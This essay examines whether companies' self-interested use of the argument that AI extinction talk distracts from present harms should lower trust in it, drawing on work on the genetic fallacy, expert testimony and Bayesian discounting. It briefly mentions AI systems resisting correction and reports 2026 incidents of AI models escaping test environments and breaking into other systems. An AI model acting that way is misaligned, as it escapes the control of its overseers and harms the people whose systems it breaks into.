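# Whether Opportunistic Use of the AI Distraction Argument Should Lower Trust in It as a Policy Guide

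## The distraction argument and the people who use it

The distraction argument is that warnings of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) draw attention, money and regulation away from harms that AI does now, and that effort should move to those harms. It became more common in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) reprints the statement. Researchers who study discrimination and surveillance use the argument, and so do executives whose companies would have to obey any new rules on advanced AI. Critics suspect some of these executives of wanting no rules at all.

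### The harms and the rules

Present harms are harms from AI systems already in use: discrimination, surveillance, fraud, harm to children, and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). For example, in The Indian Express' *Ethics precedes regulation*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that health-care systems in the United States fail more often for women, and for Black women in particular. She explained that marginalised people appear less often in the data a model learns from, so the model predicts their needs less well.

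Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to it: people misuse AI or have accidents with it, or an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction. One of the paper's examples of misuse concerns drug-design software, which researchers in 2022 easily repurposed to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. The case slightly blurs the line between present and future risks, since the software already existed but its use in an attack was hypothetical.

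A frontier rule puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been one. According to *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024), the bill initially covered models that cost $100 million or more to train, or $10 million or more to adapt from an existing model. Their developers would have had to adopt and follow safety protocols, including a shutdown procedure, to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure costing more than $500 million, or harm on a similar scale from a model acting with little human oversight.

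A present-harm rule targets something AI systems are already doing. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. In April 2026, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) judged it the current AI bill most likely to become law.

The two kinds of rule need not compete. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsor both the GUARD Act and a frontier rule that would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before release. Still, a frontier rule leaves most present harms, such as wrongful arrests, untouched because it applies only above a threshold. Zeteo's October 2026 opinion piece *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* attacked a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic on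 this point. According to the piece, the bill would let regulators step in only where a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do more than $1 billion of damage.

### Displacement, ranking and policy

The distraction argument packs three claims together, and a person can hold some of them without the rest.

One claim in the distraction argument is that attention to catastrophic risk causes a fall in attention, money or regulation for present harms. This fall is called displacement, and studies of news coverage, funding and legislation can test whether it happens.

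Another version of the argument is that present harms deserve more effort than catastrophic risk. Some people believe this because they think extinction is very unlikely, and others because they think the rights of living people should not be weighed against large hypothetical numbers.

The last is a policy conclusion, that governments, funders and journalists should move effort from catastrophic risk to present harms.

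All three appear in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an essay by Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender, which Scientific American published in print in early 2024. They rank wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software above the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They accuse corporate labs of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and ask policymakers to build on research into the harms that automated systems do to poor people and to Black and Indigenous families.

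A person can deny displacement and still want more done about present harms because of the ranking alone, or accept displacement but think extinction is the larger problem and the lost attention is justified. Even together, displacement and the ranking don't establish the policy conclusion without the further assumption that cutting effort on catastrophic risk will increase protection against present harms (transfer). Displacement does not guarantee transfer, because a newspaper that stops covering extinction may fill the space with articles about the race against China or football rather than discrimination.

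Swoboda and his co-authors, most of them philosophers, set the argument out formally, as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. (a) Hype about AI and investment in it increase. (b) Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation. (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. (d) Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist later.
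2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of AI today.

The argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction is logically valid, so the dispute is over its premises. For each effect the argument cites, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they argue that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm about existential risk. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually while playing down the risks, so talk of extinction isn't needed to explain their prominence in debates about AI. To counter the claim that legislators are distracted, they point to California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, a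 bill on catastrophic AI risks, and signed bills on deepfakes.

Their reply on corporate framing is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model unacceptable and withdrew the feature, but one embarrassing product is little evidence of how companies talk to legislators. They answer the second premise by arguing that attention is not always zero-sum, though they accept that some distraction may occur. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

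Their reconstruction covers only the causal claim about displacement. It doesn't rank harms or draw a policy conclusion, so a reader who accepts every objection in the paper learns that the causal claim is weak, but not which harms deserve more effort. The paper's authorship also matters, because one of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk and that in 2023 published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute's cause benefits if the distraction argument fails. But rejecting the paper for that reason alone would risk the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by an origin that has no bearing on its truth. The same caution applies when the speaker works for a technology company.

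### Who makes it

Timnit Gebru became known for research on racial and social bias in AI systems, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific publication, and founded the institute where Hanna works. In a CNN interview reported in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said that talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. She went further in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), saying that technology leaders market their products as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are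 really important right now".

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, gives a reason why displacement might happen. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. A longtermist multiplies the probability of extinction by the value of all the generations that extinction would prevent. If the probability is 1 per cent and the number of generations is practically infinite, the product exceeds any present harm. Anyone who allocates money this way will fund extinction research first, however many people suffer discrimination meanwhile. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risk seriously, but it objects to a method that settles the ranking in advance. This objection applies only to people who use the method,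 and many who worry about AI catastrophe expect it within their own lifetimes and do not need to count distant generations to justify giving it priority.

AlgorithmWatch also does the work it wants others to do. It develops tools for assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights, and it has studied how well chatbot safeguards against election misinformation worked in German regional and Swiss national elections.

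A colleague there, Kayser-Bril (2026), makes a historical argument for displacement in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril writes that until 2021, official American and European papers on AI risk never listed the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the first event caused the last, since companies had reasons to fight the Act whatever anyone said about extinction.

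Nick Clegg, president of global affairs at Facebook's owner, Meta, until early 2025 (Albergotti 2025, *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*), made much the same argument. In July 2023, as Meta released its Llama 2 model, Fortune (2023) reported his view that many warnings of existential threat concerned models that did not yet exist. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, he complained, according to DailyAI, that people who worry about something distant "spend less time worrying about stuff right here in front of you", and he wanted the summit to concentrate on the danger that generative AI posed to elections. He also called the fears a "moral panic" and warned against premature regulation, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. Clegg made Gebru's causal claim in nearly the same words and also named a present harm, but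 unlike Gebru, he worked for a company that stood to gain from delay.

A commercial stake alone does not make someone an opportunistic user, which here means a person who invokes an argument because its conclusion serves them and would do so whether or not it were true. Sara Hooker is a harder case than Clegg. She is a researcher who formerly worked with Google and co-founded a start-up, Adaption. In September 2026 she told NDTV, in *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, that misinformation is a serious risk and that extinction is largely not a credible one. She added that a slowdown would let a few large companies dictate the pace to everyone else. As the founder of a small company, she has an obvious interest in that conclusion. She may also be right, and nothing in the interview suggests that she would say otherwise without the company.

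### Less of this, more of that

The distraction argument's policy conclusion is that policymakers should do less about catastrophic risk and more about present harms. Having two parts makes the argument unusually easy to misuse. A company that dislikes all regulation can apply it selectively, using the first part while opposing or ignoring the second.

In practice, people can easily use one half of the argument without the other, because the two halves apply to different bills. A lobbyist who wants to help defeat a frontier rule need only say at one hearing that the real problems lie elsewhere. Nothing obliges the same lobbyist to appear at the next hearing, on biased hiring software, and ask for a strict law. That law would also cost money to comply with and enforce, whereas the first half of the argument is free.

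In 2024, Newsom did what the full argument calls for. He vetoed the frontier bill, objecting among other things that it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models, and he signed laws on deceptive AI content in elections. The White House took a different approach in the national AI framework it released in March 2026. According to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026), the framework calls for Congress to override state AI laws and create no new regulator, and it offers only limited language on deepfakes and scams. An override that broad would remove both state frontier rules and state protections against automated discrimination in housing and insurance. Companies that say "focus on real harms" could be following either pattern, and their lobbying records are the place to check which.

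### The sides in autumn 2026

In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly supported slower development and more guardrails, after a series of incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into other systems. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* restated the distraction argument against the resulting alarm. It also observed that the alarm had produced little legislation, which counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe has crowded out laws on present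 harms.

The National reported that President Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said that fear of AI must not hold the United States back against China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had accused the worriers of a "God complex". Neither remark is the distraction argument, because both men deny or belittle the danger without proposing to work on fighting discrimination or fraud instead. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, came closer to Gebru's language when he compared the companies that endorse guardrails to AT&T, which sought regulation in 1913 and got a monopoly. Gebru also speaks of "regulatory capture", in which regulation comes to serve the companies it governs, but she wants existing laws enforced against those companies.

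Suspicion of motive therefore no longer counts against only one side. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argued that warnings of extinction are poor marketing, because they invite pauses just when the laboratories need rapid growth to justify their valuations. Meta has changed its message since Clegg left. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that people could lose control of self-improving systems.

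With interested parties on every side, whether the distraction argument is true should be judged separately from whether it is a safe guide to policy. Its truth depends on whether displacement happens and whether the ranking is right, and Clegg's salary affects neither. Its safety as a guide depends on what happens when people use it to choose policy under actual political conditions, including lobbying. Suppose displacement is real and the ranking is correct, and a state legislator votes down a frontier rule for those reasons. Suppose the state then strips its AI law of the ban on algorithmic discrimination, as MacCleery says Colorado did in March 2026. The state would now have neither protection, even though the legislator reasoned from true premises.

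## When the source of an argument bears on whether it is true

Nick Clegg was working for Meta when he said that fear of distant dangers draws attention from present ones. Many listeners will feel that this counts against his claim. Logic teachers usually warn students against that inference, and they are right that a speaker's profiting from a claim does not show it is false. But other conclusions drawn from a speaker's motive are sounder, and some of them affect how much weight a company's endorsement deserves.

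### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy takes its name from "genesis", not genes. According to Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s, and one early discussion is in a 1934 textbook by the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. At that time, the term referred more narrowly to confusing a scientific theory's history with its logical structure.

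In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how a person comes to an idea, from the context of justification, how evidence supports it. A physicist may find a theorem in some obscure way, but has to reconstruct it for the public to show how the facts support it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, mentions a suggestion that Reichenbach also had a political reason for the distinction. If a hypothesis's validity doesn't depend on who proposed it, there is no basis for dividing science into Jewish and Aryan.

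Logic textbooks now apply the term "genetic fallacy" to beliefs of every kind, but they define it differently. Some count any judgment of a belief based on its origins, while others count only rejections. Klement points out that the narrower definition does not fit the usual explanation of the mistake, which is that origins are irrelevant to truth. If they are irrelevant, praising a source no more supports a claim than condemning the source refutes it. So anyone who considers Clegg's motives irrelevant to the distraction argument cannot then count Timnit Gebru's integrity in its favour.

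*Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2021) uses the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany had one, but that has no bearing on whether such bans are wise, because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming and people would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. The distraction argument is a harder case, because the evidence that talk of extinction displaces concern for present harms is much thinner, and people with little evidence of their own rely on what others say.

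Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about extinction from AI, finds the idea of a genetic fallacy strange at first. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) he asks what could determine a belief's reliability if its causes do not. People trust a move from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because they understand how it searches the possible continuations of a game, even though they cannot search them all themselves. He has a point about reliability, but a bad motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false.

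### What a motive cannot change

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues' version of the distraction argument is valid, and nothing in it depends on who states it. Clegg's salary cannot make it invalid, because the same argument is valid whether he or Gebru states it.

A motive cannot make a true premise false. One claimed effect is that political leaders aim their proposals at AI that may exist later, and a count of bills would help to settle whether they do. In Klement's example, the belief that a cat is on a mat is true if the cat is there, whether a priest or a convict holds it, and even if a blow to the head caused it.

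He thinks the fallacy is still arguably common in politics. Suppose a politician takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her ambition does not make the position wrong. If the position instead lost her campaign contributions, people might admire her courage, but that would not make her right. The same goes for a senator who opposes a frontier AI rule to please technology donors, and for one who supports it and loses those donors.

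Ward identifies what is missing from this kind of inference. In his example, Andy, who has paranoid schizophrenia, claims that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities. He makes the claim mainly because of his illness, and a critic concludes that it is false. But people who care about Andy may be monitoring him without the critic's knowledge, so the premises can be true and the conclusion false. The inference is weak even as a probabilistic one, because Andy's illness gives those people a reason to watch him.

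The critic could make the argument valid by adding the premise that whatever a person says because of this illness is false, but that premise is not true. A weaker premise, that most such claims are false, would need evidence.

The case against a company has the same problem. "Meta used the distraction argument because delay was profitable, so the argument is false" needs the premise that whatever a company says for profit is false. But drug companies profit from saying that their effective drugs work. Someone defending the weaker premise, that most profitable claims are false, would have to count how many are. The count would also have to cover claims about which dangers deserve priority, not company statements in general.

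### When the cause of a belief is evidence

Even so, the cause of a belief is sometimes good evidence about whether it is true. Klement describes several patterns of reasoning in which it is.

In the simplest pattern, the fact itself caused the belief. For example, an editor might believe that stories about extinction push out stories about faulty welfare software because she watched her own newspaper drop a story about the software for one about extinction. Her belief is true, at least of her newspaper. Klement admits that this pattern is close to circular, because we must already know the fact to know that it caused the belief.

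A belief can also come from a reliable process, one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Klement's example is a person with good eyesight looking at a medium-sized object in daylight from a few feet away. For displacement, a similar example might be a researcher who measured several years of news coverage with a method that had worked well before. Someone who knew only that the researcher's belief came from this method would have good reason to accept it, though it could still be false.

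The belief may instead come from some other fact that makes it likely to be true. If a campaigner believes in displacement because a foundation's accounts show grants moving from discrimination research to extinction research, those accounts are evidence for it regardless of what one thinks of the campaigner.

A belief's origin can also count against its truth in the same ways, but such cases are rare. Klement imagines mirrors arranged around the mat so that a cat under it appears to be on it. The cat's position then helps cause the belief that it is on the mat and also makes that belief false. Klement also describes anti-reliable processes, which produce false beliefs more often than true ones. A teenager who believes the opposite of everything his parents believe is using one, if his parents are usually right.

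A claim's origin can support it more easily than refute it because most bad ways of forming beliefs are merely unreliable. Klement mentions wishful thinking and the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives haphazard answers to yes-or-no questions. The toy's answers have no connection with the truth, so learning that a belief came from it removes a reason for the belief but doesn't add a reason against it. An origin could refute a belief only if the process that produced it tended to get things wrong. People have few such processes, whereas eyesight, memory and careful measurement all tend to get things right.

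A company's communications department may choose messages because they are useful, without considering whether they are true, which makes it an unreliable source. Its choice of the distraction argument would count against the argument only if useful messages about AI policy were false more often than true.

Margaret Crouch examined a claim with this structure in 1991. According to Klement's account of her discussion, some feminist writers could be read as arguing that men often form beliefs in biased ways, and that these ways usually produce false beliefs. If both parts were true, the fact that a claim came from a man could be some evidence against it. Crouch saw serious problems with this criticism, although she went on to write what she called a "limited" defence of genetic reasoning. A critic of AI companies would likewise have to show that they are commercially biased and that this bias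 usually leads to false claims. The bias is easy to show, but the link to false claims is much harder, and evidence of bias alone does not establish it.

An industry's denials that its products do harm might meet that standard. The distraction argument is not such a denial, at least on its face, because a company that makes the argument concedes that AI is doing harm now.

### A better explanation of why people agree

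People seldom know what caused a belief, even their own, and have to infer it. Klement, writing in 2002, imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He knows that he does not pick up such beliefs at random, so the best explanation is that he read it somewhere reliable and it is probably true. The fact that someone holds a belief can therefore be evidence that it is true.

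Supporters of the distraction argument could reason in the same way. Researchers on bias, a European non-profit and Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain, all say that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, and they would be unlikely to agree unless it did. A critic may fairly answer that Clegg's agreement is better explained by what his employer, Meta, stood to gain from delay. The critic is entitled to dispute the cause of Clegg's belief, though this resembles the genetic fallacy, because the supporters' argument already relied on that cause. If the critic is right, Clegg's agreement no longer supports the argument, but talk of extinction may still crowd out attention to present harms.

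This kind of reply needs a separate explanation for each believer. Meta's interest does not explain why Gebru holds the view. Someone might say she holds it because researchers overrate the importance of their own subject, but that too would only remove a reason for belief.

Another of Klement's examples shows why motive can weaken an argument from agreement but not a deductive argument. A man in a business suit walks into a convenience store, and an onlooker infers that he will buy something. The inference is reasonable until she notices his ski mask and pistol. New information can undermine an inference to the best explanation, but no added premise can make a valid deductive argument invalid. The news that Meta profits from delay can therefore undermine "Clegg agrees, so it is probably true", but it has no effect on the two-premise argument in Swoboda and colleagues' paper.

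If researchers believed in displacement before Meta took up the idea, Meta's motives played no part in forming their belief. Even a critic who judges arguments entirely by their origins would then have no reason to hold Meta's later use of the idea against the researchers.

### Arguments and testimony

A listener can examine an argument without trusting the person who offers it, but accepting testimony means taking the speaker's word. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives two examples of how the speaker then matters. In the first, a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that the listener has never considered. The listener has more reason to accept it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old. In the second, a driver resting with her eyes closed hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing car, then opens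 her eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The descriptions may still be correct, but she no longer has a reason to believe them.

Some philosophers hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman observes that this rule doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can accept both claims. News readers faced this problem in September 2026, when Sara Hooker played down the risk of extinction and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned of it.

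Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record

Interests are a legitimate item on the list, but only one of five. They are hard to weigh here because both people have them. Hooker runs a start-up that a slowdown might hurt, and Hubinger works for a company that promotes itself as careful about safety.

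Most public arguments rely partly on testimony. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot judge its truth, and exoteric if it lies outside the specialist field and a layperson may be able to check it. Experts' arguments usually contain many esoteric premises, such as Clegg's remark that many warnings concerned models that did not yet exist. A legislator could see which models were on the market, but she could not see what companies were training or predict what those models would be able to do. She had to trust somebody on those points, and Meta's interest was a good reason to ask someone outside Meta. Clegg's complaint about the British AI Safety Summit required less trust, because anyone with the programme could compare how much time it gave each subject.

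A listener who cannot judge the premises may still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first knows more. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them. Lobbyists practise the same skills, so a polished performance at a hearing is poor evidence that a company understands which harms matter most.

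*Living with Ignorance* says that when an expert's economic, professional or personal interests differ from the listener's, the listener must take seriously the possibility of deception. Such a difference does not prove that the expert is lying. How much to discount the testimony depends on how likely the expert would be to say the same thing if it were false.

### Remarks about the speaker

Logic textbooks use the term "circumstantial ad hominem" for the reply that a speaker holds a view out of self-interest or bias, and they usually list it as a fallacy. David Hitchcock argues in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* that it doesn't belong on the list. He takes a fallacy to be a mistake in reasoning that is common in real arguments and tends to deceive, and he thinks people who allege bias seldom make the mistake the textbooks describe.

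One of Hitchcock's cases comes from a 2005 public talk on climate change. The speaker showed a slide saying that people with much to lose from a policy change backed almost all criticisms of global climate predictions. Asked what the audience should conclude, he answered that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such remarks normally serve as a warning to examine the opponent's argument very carefully, and the speaker agreed enthusiastically. Hitchcock concludes that people may legitimately consider an author's affiliation but should not treat bias as proof that a position is wrong.

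Hitchcock's charitable reading may be too generous. The speaker accepted wording that Hitchcock offered him after the event, and his first answer was harsher. No one knows what the audience concluded. But Hitchcock's account of which conclusion is legitimate does not depend on how often people draw only that conclusion. Saying "Much of the criticism of frontier rules comes from companies that would have to obey them" gives people a fair reason to read the criticism closely, but it does not answer the criticism.

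For most of its history, "ad hominem" meant arguing from what an opponent had already conceded. Hitchcock traces the term to a form of debate that worked this way, and John Locke still used it in that sense in 1689. A legislator can use the older method on a company that says present harms should come first by asking it to support a bill on biased hiring software. If the company refuses, it needs to explain why, although its refusal does not show that biased hiring is unimportant.

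Such a request makes sense if arguing is more than presenting proofs. The logician Douglas Walton, whom Ward quotes, defines argument as a social and verbal way of trying to resolve a difference between parties. One party can reasonably ask another to reconcile its words with its conduct, even when the answer will not settle the facts.

### When hypocrisy counts

A father who smokes tells his son not to smoke, and the son replies that his father does it too. Textbooks classify this reply as a fallacy called tu quoque, Latin for "you too", because smoking is unhealthy whatever the father does. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, thinks the son has a point. In his reconstruction, the father recommends a course of action for a certain reason but does not follow it himself, so he is insincere about either the recommendation or the reason. An authority has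 to be sincere, so the father is not an authority on the matter. This conclusion is about the father's authority and leaves open whether smoking is safe.

Aikin adds three conditions so that the charge isn't made too easily. The circumstances must be similar. A child who objects that his father stays up later, for example, has overlooked that adults need less sleep. The inconsistency must be regular, because a vegetarian who gives in once and eats ribs is weak-willed but may be sincere. And the words and the conduct must be close in time, because an atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has probably just changed his mind.

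All these conditions matter when a company asks for attention to present harms but opposes rules on them. A company that objects to one badly drafted bill may still want a better one. A single letter to a committee may be an exception, but several years of lobbying against every serious proposal would be hard to explain that way. Timing also matters, so Alexandr Wang's later warning about losing control of AI does not show that Clegg was insincere when he spoke for Meta in 2023.

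Aikin extends the point to people who rely on someone else's authority. In his example, a speaker cites Al Gore on global warming and is told that Gore travels by aeroplane. Doubts about Gore's sincerity weaken the speaker's case if it depends on Gore's word, but not if it depends on temperature records. Similarly, a senator who quotes Meta on the importance of present harms should expect questions about Meta's lobbying, but would not need to answer them if the case relied on figures for wrongful arrests instead.

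*Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments* (Lumer, 2011) describes the traditional view that "you too" is a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument. Aikin gives it more force, since he thinks it can remove a speaker's authority. Under both views, a speaker's hypocrisy does not by itself make their claim false.

### Endorsements that add nothing

If one company's endorsement is weak evidence, many endorsements are not necessarily stronger. Goldman describes a guru with a thousand followers who would believe whatever he believed, so their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to think him right. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four are repeating it uncritically.

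This applies even when companies don't copy one another. Suppose ten AI companies separately decide to tell legislators to focus on present harms, each because a frontier rule would cost it money. Each would have said the same even if talk of extinction took no attention from those harms, so their agreement shows only that they dislike frontier rules.

David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) disputes Goldman's general principle, arguing that endorsers who lack independence can sometimes add evidence and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A student who would have left her teacher after a few serious mistakes provides some evidence in the teacher's favor by staying. A company that would drop a discredited argument to avoid embarrassment may also provide a little evidence for the argument by continuing to use it. An opportunistic company provides none,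 because it would use the argument either way. Whether a particular company is opportunistic is a factual question.

An endorsement that adds no support for an argument still doesn't weaken it. If Gebru or Melanie Mitchell had good grounds for the distraction argument before a company adopted it, those grounds are just as good afterwards.

The table applies these distinctions to six conclusions people might draw from companies' use of the distraction argument. An inference counts as "sound" here if it makes the conclusion reasonable, even if it doesn't prove it.

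| Inference | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use it, so it is false. | Unsound | It needs the further premise that what companies say out of interest is usually false. Evidence of bias does not supply this. |
| Companies use it, so the researchers who make it are less credible. | Unsound | The companies' motives did not cause the researchers' belief, unless the researchers depend on the companies in some way. |
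| Many companies use it, so it is probably true. | Unsound | A shared interest in avoiding frontier rules explains the agreement at least as well. |
| A company vouches for something outsiders cannot check and gains if they believe it, so they should look for other evidence. | Sound | This is testimony, and the speaker's interests bear on its reliability. |
| A company asks for priority for present harms but opposes rules on them, so it is not an authority on priorities. | Sound under conditions | The opposition must be regular, close in time and directed at rules that fit the company's stated aim. |
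| Companies would use it whether or not it were true, so their endorsement adds no support. | Sound | The endorsement would be just as likely if the argument were false. The premise itself needs evidence. |

The conduct of companies that use the argument can also bear on it more directly, because its policy conclusion depends on transfer, which they can help bring about or prevent. If they use the argument to defeat a frontier rule and then help defeat a rule against biased hiring software, their conduct is evidence against transfer. A critic who cites that conduct is not judging the argument by its source, but would need a record of what the companies did, because a motive to oppose a rule does not prove that they opposed it.

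## How far a careful listener should discount an interested speaker

Suppose a state senator has no idea whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. A researcher with nothing at stake tells her that it does, and then an AI company tells her the same. She should weigh each statement by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

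### Counting endorsements

The numbers in this example and the later ones about AI policy are invented. The senator starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that displacement happens. The researcher is three times as likely to say it happens if it does as if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Using Bayes' rule, the senator multiplies her odds by this ratio and gets 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

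If she treats the company as a second independent researcher, she multiplies by 3 again and reaches 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If she then learns that the company would have said the same thing whether or not displacement happens, its ratio is 1, and she should go back to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

The 15-point fall only corrects a mistake in her arithmetic, though it can feel like evidence against the claim. If she lowered her confidence to 50 per cent, she would be discarding the researcher's evidence along with the company's. Lowering it below 75 per cent merely because the company agrees would be the genetic fallacy.

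Most speakers care at least a little about the truth. Suppose the company would claim that displacement happens with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.75 if it doesn't, because a false claim might embarrass it. The claim is then 1.2 times as likely if displacement happens, so hearing it should raise a listener's belief in displacement from 75 to about 78 per cent. A careful listener can therefore be right to discount nearly all of what an interested speaker says while still giving it a little weight.

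### What people do when they learn of a conflict of interest

In experiments, ordinary readers discount interested speakers heavily. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 college students 24 scientific claims, half of them decoys. Each of the other twelve came from a named scientist, and a sentence attacking the scientist or the research followed six of them.

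In one claim, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some students read that his study had no control group, while others read that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years. The students then rated the claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), having been told to judge its truth and not the scientist. The researchers repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The table gives the average change in support compared with the same claims presented alone.

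| Sentence added after the claim | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | -0.63 | -0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | -0.70 | -0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | -0.79 | -0.93 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | -0.59 | -0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | -0.07 | -0.07 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | -0.15 | -0.12 |

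In both groups, the differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant, and the last two rows did not differ significantly from zero. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, a flaw in the study did no more damage than a conflict of interest.

The readers had one sentence of testimony about an obscure subject, and both the missing control group and the consulting fee gave them reason to rely on it less, so the result does not show that they were irrational. But the experiment can't show whether they discounted it by the right amount, because nobody rated the claim without a scientist's endorsement. The experiment's starting point was the endorsed claim, which corresponds to the senator's 90 per cent, and it has no equivalent of her 75 per cent.

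Before any attack, the average rating of one claim was 3.03, on a scale with its midpoint at 3.5. The students' average shift for a conflict of interest would move that rating to 3.62, which is close to neutral and about where people who ignored the scientist would end up. This is only a small hint, because it comes from one claim out of twelve and a rating of how far someone favours a claim is not a probability.

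If an accusation of bias can discredit a claim as effectively as a real flaw in the evidence, people can also use it against true claims. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in biomedicine. Opponents of a frontier AI rule can likewise accuse safety researchers of making their living from fear, and supporters can accuse the rule's critics of making theirs from AI.

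Doctors have better reason than most people to be wary of an interested source. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes several studies which found that industry-funded trials report positive conclusions more often than other trials, and internal documents, released through lawsuits, that show companies selecting favourable results. Yet the paper's own three-arm randomised trial with general practitioners found no evidence that reporting the funding source or conflict of interest had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions.

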